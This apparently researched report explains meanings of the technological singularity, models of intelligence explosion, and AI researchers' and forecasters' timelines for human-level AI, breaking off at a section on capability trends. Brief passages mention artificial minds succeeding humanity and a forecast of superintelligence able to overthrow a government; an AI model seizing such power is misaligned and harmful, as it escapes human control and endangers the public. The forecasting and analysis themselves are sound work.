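# Human-Level AI and the Technological Singularity: Whether Either Is Likely by 2050, and Whether One Needs the Other

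## What do people mean by a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), changes human life so much that past experience is no longer a useful guide to the future. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) gives about the broadest definition in use, "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization". This covers at least two different events. One is a social and political upheaval that follows once machines can do what people do. The other is an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves ever faster and far surpass human ability. In principle, either could happen without the other.

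People who talk about the singularity do not always say which event they mean. In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. A month earlier, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Clark co-wrote, said that the productivity gains from automating AI research were still below the level an intelligence explosion would need. Both statements can be true if "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean different things.

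### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word came into the subject through an obituary. The mathematician Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an account of a friend's life and work, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to the way people live. These gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. That one sentence is all there is. It has no date in it and no thinking machines. (In mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles towards no limit at all, not even infinity, so the phrase may have had as much to do with unpredictability as with speed.)

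The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in a 1965 article, which the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later quoted at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He also thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Many later quotations leave out that condition.

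Vinge named the event, first on a panel in 1982 and then in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives the *Omni* passage as its earliest example of "singularity" in this sense. In that passage, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then become as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The worry was partly professional, because Vinge wrote that a novelist setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

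Vinge's 1993 essay added a date range and several possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the brain. Vinge also distinguished this idea from von Neumann's, which still seemed to concern ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of a singularity, so sweeping technological change without it would not qualify and would only produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

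The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the term less strictly. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of the book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that human life is irreversibly transformed. People keep up by merging with their machines and becoming far more intelligent themselves. Kurzweil explained the mathematical sense of the word with 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks to zero, but said that real growth rates would stay finite and would only look like a rupture to people without enhancements. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, by the end of the 2020s. By extending trends in computing, he put the Singularity itself in 2045. Vinge's notes for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) list Kurzweil's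 book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose start and end people may dispute. A "hard takeoff" would be over in a very short time.

### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007 people were mixing these ideas together in public discussion, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who did much to popularise the idea of machines improving themselves. In a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), he separated three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

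- **Accelerating change** is the school of Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology helps to produce more technology, so the recent past understates how much change to expect. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that forecasters can therefore date future inventions with fair precision.
- **Event horizon** is Vinge's school. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.
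- **Intelligence explosion** is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that technology which improves intelligence closes a loop, since intelligence is what produces technology. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches superintelligence or runs into physical limits.

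The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. The forecast also assumes that smarter minds would not change the trend, which the explosion school denies. On a logarithmic chart, accelerating change of the usual exponential kind is a straight line, and an explosion would bend that line upwards.

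Yudkowsky dismissed definitions of the singularity that come without an argument. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) includes such definitions and lists nine meanings found in the literature.

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology shortens the time needed to develop still better technology |
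| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human minds come into existence |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows anyone to foresee the future |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation replaces the old one, for example when artificial minds succeed humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
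| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast within a finite time |

Several of these are compatible, and many authors mix them. But they lead to different curves, and a little mathematics makes the differences plain. Let X stand for the level of technology or knowledge, and suppose that it grows at the rate

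X′ = gX^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year. That is exponential growth, and no date on the curve is special. If φ is below 1, knowledge keeps growing but the yearly percentage falls. If φ is above 1, the percentage itself rises as knowledge accumulates, and the curve shoots up to infinity on a definite date. With φ equal to 2, for instance, every doubling takes half as long as the one before. A first doubling in ten years means a second in five and a third in two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. A date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite is a mathematical singularity. Sandberg found few if any people who expected such a thing of real technology, and took the infinite value as a sign that some factor missing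 from the equation must take over before the date arrives.

In the inflexion-point sense, the singularity is the midpoint of a logistic curve, where progress is fastest and about to slow. In the logistic model, X′ = a(K − X)X, knowledge grows almost exponentially at first, then more slowly, and levels off at a maximum, K. Sandberg cites David LePoire's logistic fit to the history of physics, which puts that field's singularity, in this sense, at 1925.

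One version of the singularity, which Sandberg calls linear takeover, involves no acceleration. Human ability stays constant while machine ability rises at a steady rate from a very low start. For decades little seems to happen, because observers pay little attention to differences between weak machines. People are then generally surprised when machine ability passes through the narrow range of human ability and keeps rising at the same rate.

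The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model at the opposite extreme in 1985. It starts when machines come close to human problem-solving ability and begin to count as additional computer scientists. A larger community of computer scientists makes the price of computing fall faster, and cheaper computing buys more machine scientists. If the price is halving every four years at the start, and one year's spending could buy as much research capacity at starting prices as all human computer scientists combined, the equations reach infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending they take about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one. The model has no diminishing returns, meaning that later discoveries are no harder than earlier ones, so these figures show how explosive the loop is under that assumption but mean little as forecasts.

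Historical data on population, economic output or inventions can count for or against models in which some long process has been accelerating all along. According to Sandberg, such data probably cannot support or refute models of an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Those depend on a kind of mind that did not exist when the data were collected. Past growth, whether accelerating or slowing, is therefore weak evidence about whether machines will one day improve themselves explosively. Sandberg also noted in 2009 that there were few models of an intelligence explosion. Economists and philosophers have since written many more and introduced new definitions.

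### The main terms

*Human-level AI* means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well and at comparable cost. Cost matters because a system that matched a good engineer at a thousand times the salary would be a major scientific achievement but would replace very few engineers. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a loose synonym that companies and forecasters define differently. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. These terms don't specify how fast one stage follows another.

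A *socio-political transition* is a change in work, wealth, power and government on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger, however fast or slow the AI progress that causes it.

*Intelligence acceleration* is a rising rate of improvement in AI ability, caused by AI's own contribution to AI research. Faster improvement that comes only from investors paying for more chips doesn't count. An *intelligence explosion* is the extreme case, which Chan and colleagues define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. Three years of progress in three months, a twelvefold speed-up, would clearly qualify, while a doubling of the pace would only be acceleration. The boundary is vague, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases, such as two years of progress in ten months.

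Economists often mean something stricter. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the less dramatic case in which AI systems can keep AI progress speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and every other outside input stay fixed.

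A process can meet either definition of an explosion without meeting the other. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of growth of the form A′ = A log(A), where A is the capability of an AI system. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential and might pack decades of progress into weeks, but it would fail the test of Cunningham and colleagues because A is still finite on every future date. A curve that reaches infinity three centuries from now would pass their test even if nobody alive today noticed anything unusual. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that real capabilities will become infinite; researchers typically expect the model to stop matching reality before then. Reaching infinity is a useful property of equations, but nobody will ever be able to report that it happened. People could check in 2050 whether years of progress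 had been squeezed into months, so from here on this report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues define it.

Writers also use *recursive self-improvement* (RSI) for almost any of this. Ord applies it to every case in which AI helps to build better AI, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. Cunningham and colleagues observe that other writers reserve it for AI that has fully automated its own development. Even fully automated development would not necessarily be fast, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than automated researchers' ability to find them.

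### Is acceleration required?

People who ask whether a singularity needs accelerating AI may be asking about arrival or about impact.

AI might reach human level by 2050 at its present pace of improvement, or it might first have to speed up its own development. Which is right depends on how far today's systems are from human level and how fast the gap is closing. Steady progress can be enough if the remaining distance is short, as in a linear takeover. In Solomonoff's model, too, progress accelerates only after machines have approached human ability, so the acceleration can't be what gets them that far.

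The impact of human-level AI might depend on whether it leads to superintelligence, or a very large supply of human-level workers might be enough to change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Vinge expected no true singularity without superhuman minds. But in a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which Sandberg summarises, growth becomes at least ten times faster and the economy doubles in months once machines are cheap enough to replace human workers, even if technological progress does not speed up. Much of the effect comes from factories being able to produce new machine workers to meet demand, whereas human workers have to grow up first. The result depends on the assumption that machines can replace people in most jobs, but it shows that impact without acceleration is a coherent possibility.

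People can answer the question about arrival without committing to an answer about impact. Someone could believe that only self-accelerating research will produce human-level AI by 2050, and also that human-level AI would overturn the economy without further acceleration. A middle position is also possible, in which AI speeds up research enough to bring human-level AI forward by five or ten years without coming near an explosion.

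If impact and explosion are separate, there are four possible worlds in 2050.

| | No intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **No socio-political transition** | AI progress levels off, and AI settles in as one more useful technology, like spreadsheets or search engines. | AI systems redesign themselves at enormous speed inside a few companies, while most workplaces and governments go on much as before. |
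| **Socio-political transition** | AI improves steadily to human level, and over twenty years cheap copies of it take over most office work. | Automated research turns human-level AI into superintelligence within a year, and institutions cannot keep up. |

The literature describes two ways an explosion could happen without a transition, the strangest-sounding of the four cases. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising the tests that AI researchers use, from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve explosively at the narrow ones and remain mediocre at running a hospital. Chan and colleagues add that even AI with generally superhuman abilities might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

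These mechanisms could hold back a transition for different lengths of time. Narrow capabilities might stay narrow indefinitely. Slow experiments and supply chains could delay a transition, but they seem less convincing as reasons why a society with superhuman AI would never change. The date of an explosion therefore matters a great deal to what happens by 2050. If an explosion came in 2045 and its effects took ten years to reach the wider world, the transition would not yet have happened in 2050, even though it was on its way.

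## How likely is human-level AI by 2050, according to forecasters?

Recent forecasts for human-level AI run from 2027 into the next century. Forecasters disagree about the technology, but a surprising amount of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. Many forecasters also changed their minds during 2026, so an estimate from that spring may not match the same person's view in December.

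### AI researchers in 2023

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the project's October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues.

Of these, 1,714 estimated when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury duty, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their pooled forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. HLMI is a harder test than human-level AI, which concerns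 cognitive work, because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery.

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The pooled forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

These two dates are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is difficult to see which occupation would remain for another 69 years. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without disruption. And before the question about all labour, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck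 drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate probably leads people to give later dates than just reading the words "every task".

If that is the explanation, we still can't tell which answer is better. The 2047 date may be too early because people forgot the hard cases, or the 2116 date may be too late because people pictured today's machines attempting those jobs instead of a machine that could already do everything else. But the gap does show that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

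Another difference in wording moves the answer from one side of 2050 to the other. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and they put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

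The 2047 date also depends on statistical choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, which may not be the typical researcher's own date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

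The change in forecasts over time is more informative than any single date. Even the framing that gave the later forecast in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. AI Impacts has since released another survey, from 2024. The full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The typical respondent in 2023 thought superintelligence was likely to follow human-level AI eventually but unlikely to follow at once. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, rising to 60% within thirty years. Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times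 faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

### The LEAP panel in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people about AI every month. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, as well as 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

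The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counted as AGI if it outperformed a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is fairly close to human-level AI, but somewhat stricter about quality and looser about cost.

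Panelists forecast AGI indirectly, by giving the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put this at 80%. If the panel did agree, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The median year of 2050 is easy to misread as a 50% chance by 2050. It applies only to the futures in which the panel does come to agree, and the experts gave those futures 80%. Multiplying the two gives

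0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The same method gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. For the superforecasters it gives 40% by 2047, and so slightly more by 2050.

This is only an approximation, because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. For example, three imaginary panelists might give AGI before 2100 a chance of 95%, 80% and 50%, respectively. If it does arrive by then, they give it a 20%, 90% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' overall chances for 2050 are 19%, 72% and 25%, so the median is 25%. If the same six numbers were paired differently (95% with 50%, 80% with 20%, 50% with 90%), the median would be 45%. Working out the true figure would require each person's pair of answers.

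A panel might also take years to agree that AGI had arrived, especially if the systems were excellent at most jobs but surprisingly poor at a few. The forecast for AGI itself would then be earlier than the forecast for the panel's agreement.

LEAP's first wave also asked panelists to predict other people's future opinions. They read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each one. The institute mistakenly presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these estimates don't show how confident panelists are. A panelist who is certain that 30% will choose "slow" and one who thinks this barely more likely than not will both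 write down 30%. The institute corrected its report. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

The post also argued that the "slow" description was already ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that this might have pulled people's answers upwards. One of the survey's designers replied that the panelists were sophisticated enough to choose the best match among three options. But sophistication may not do much to protect people from being swayed by how a question is presented. The post cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events.

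### The forecasts of autumn 2026

LEAP's eighth wave closed before a series of surprising advances. People who publish their own forecasts reacted quickly. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, documented in unusual detail how its thinking changed.

The group tracks several milestones. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI that a company would choose to do research over the world's best human researchers working without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it a stricter standard than human-level AI.

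In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their dates for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly but introduced a method simple enough to follow by hand.

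The method starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, which is a gain of 1 over working without AI (uplift minus 1). Kokotajlo also assumed that the gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

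Nobody knows the starting uplift very well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as roughly the lowest plausible figure, while employees at Anthropic had estimated about 4 in an internal survey. With everything else unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and 4 moves it to autumn 2027. The date therefore depends fairly little on the starting uplift, provided that growth is exponential and continues. A doubling time of ten months would also push the date to early 2030. Halstead thought the full version of the model was overconfident, and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

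In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for most of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every member of the group now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive during 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

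There are reasons to be cautious about this update. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's August model, so large a speed-up by November had a less than 4% chance, and the group had not worked out why the model failed so badly. Several of the methods in the new post also depend on data from a single company. However, the model's error was to predict too little progress, and forecasters ought to change their forecast after seeing an event that their model had rated so unlikely.

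Others also shortened their forecasts. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. After watching AI advance in fields where a computer can check the answers, he gave a much shorter forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Two weeks later, he hosted Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil for a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Patel's conversation with Christiano, an AI safety researcher, earlier that month. In the trade press, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

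| Forecaster, November 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in Patel | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, in Patel | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
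| Paul Christiano, in Mowshowitz | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |

Erdil took the more sceptical side of the debate, but gave a median date for full automation that is ten years earlier than the LEAP experts' median for AGI and 76 years earlier than the date AI researchers gave in 2023 for full automation. Patel had expected the guests to disagree more sharply, but they agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% is not very large and that serious planning is needed in either case.

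These people are not a random sample of experts. People who suspect that AI will soon transform the world are more likely to become full-time AI forecasters, and podcast hosts invite guests with something striking to say. The larger surveys are better in this respect, though not perfect. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is evidence against a heavy bias in who took part. But respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, so the mix of people in a sample can change a survey's forecast date.

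### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but we can check how the same kinds of forecaster did on questions that have already been resolved. Todd (2026), who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, did this for the 18 months up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

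Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over a thousand expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, and was more bullish than most of the panel. By September 2026, the best score had reached 94%.

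The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own panel, whose forecasts were too low. In November and December 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The jump was therefore less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but a model still reached the score forecast for the end of 2030 within weeks. The institute's earlier research had found that experts and superforecasters also predicted scores that were too low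 on three other benchmarks.

The survey wave that produced the AGI dates has a similar flaw. Panelists forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025, and most of the median forecasts were close. For FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%. At first, the clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch later revised the result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%, which put it further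 from the median forecast of 60%. Both forecasts were again too low. People seem to have predicted progress fairly well over a few months and much worse over several years, as one would expect if they underrate how quickly steady growth adds up.

Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, which made those forecasts too low. That error is easy to correct, and Todd's forecasts improved after 2025, so the next forecasts will not necessarily be too low as well.

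Forecasters' errors about AI have been smaller on questions closer to ordinary work. AI reached benchmark scores years earlier than they expected, but company revenue grew only months ahead of their forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Human-level AI would have to do ordinary work, so a panel whose predictions for mathematics were far too late may have been only slightly late in predicting when AI could do an accountant's whole job.

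There is also a long record of forecasts that were too early, such as I. J. Good's of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. More recently, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. Four of those five had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are not much of a sample. Todd rates company leaders' forecasts more favorably, finding that a reader who had stretched their "six months" to "six to 18 months" would have done well. The two assessments are compatible because a prediction that the ledger marks as failed can still be a useful warning if it comes true nine months late.

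Leaders of AI companies have an interest in predicting short timelines, which helps them raise money and recruit staff. This is a reason to rely more on their arguments than on their authority. Anthropic, for example, has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but judged it not precise enough and unlikely to come true.

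Researchers without such a stake have erred in both directions. Between the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, the predicted dates for many milestones moved later, and 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had a later date by 2023. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Neither group is therefore clearly the better one to defer to, and the three-year gap between the LEAP experts' 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047 deserves little attention.

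### Correcting the panel's estimate

The quartiles in LEAP's answers show how much the estimate for human-level AI by 2050 would change if the experts' dates are too late. Suppose their 80% chance of AGI before 2100 is right, but all their dates are 15 years too late. Then the chance they gave for 2065 applies to 2050, and the estimate for 2050 rises from 40% to 60%. A correction of about ten years would bring the panel's median to Erdil's 2040 and raise the estimate for 2050 to a little over 50%. After the events of autumn 2026, a correction of that size seems reasonable, though the panel's better record on economic questions is a reason not to make a much larger one based on benchmarks alone.

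A deliberate slowdown, however, could delay human-level AI. Lifland and colleagues assume there will be no substantial slowdown, and Christiano's estimate of 1 in 3 is conditional on the same assumption. That assumption could fail, because more than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A pause of three or four years would ruin a forecast for 2027, but only a much longer one would make much difference to most forecasts for 2050.

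The shortest forecasts also depend on AI speeding up its own development. Patel expects automated research to fit a great deal of progress into a single year, and Kokotajlo's forecast is explicitly about an intelligence explosion. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues made a rough estimate that leaves out acceleration. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then projected the rest at the same average pace. The median projection reached human level in 2042, 19 years after the survey.

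## Would steady progress reach human-level AI by 2050 without any speed-up?

The 2042 projection depends on researchers' impressions of how far their own fields had come. Evaluators have since built scales that measure successive AI models directly, so we can redo the projection with those measurements. Steady progress here means that AI keeps improving at about its present pace for another 24 years, with no further boost from its own contribution to AI research.

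### What models can do in late 2026

The Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI's AI solved in September 2026 concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that when an outside force acts on the fluid, the equations can produce infinite values within a finite time. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists this result alongside others from the same year. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

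Many tests have also become too easy for the models they were written to evaluate. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98%. Practical software work has advanced too. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and AI that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

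But the same generation of models can't yet do the work of a small research organisation. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied Epoch's standards for its employees. In October, the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A second round in November included newer models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

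A score of 65% does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it, and that models may be meeting the easier requirements first. But "none on any task" slightly understates what models can do, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

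AI also has a lot of room to improve on other tests of professional work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored just 12% on their test, which covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. They chose those fields for their economic value and wanted a test at the frontier, so 12% is not an estimate of how much ordinary work AI can do.

### Measuring the trend

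The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI fitted straight lines through the models that had the highest score when they came out. The line for conventional language models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, starts in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year.

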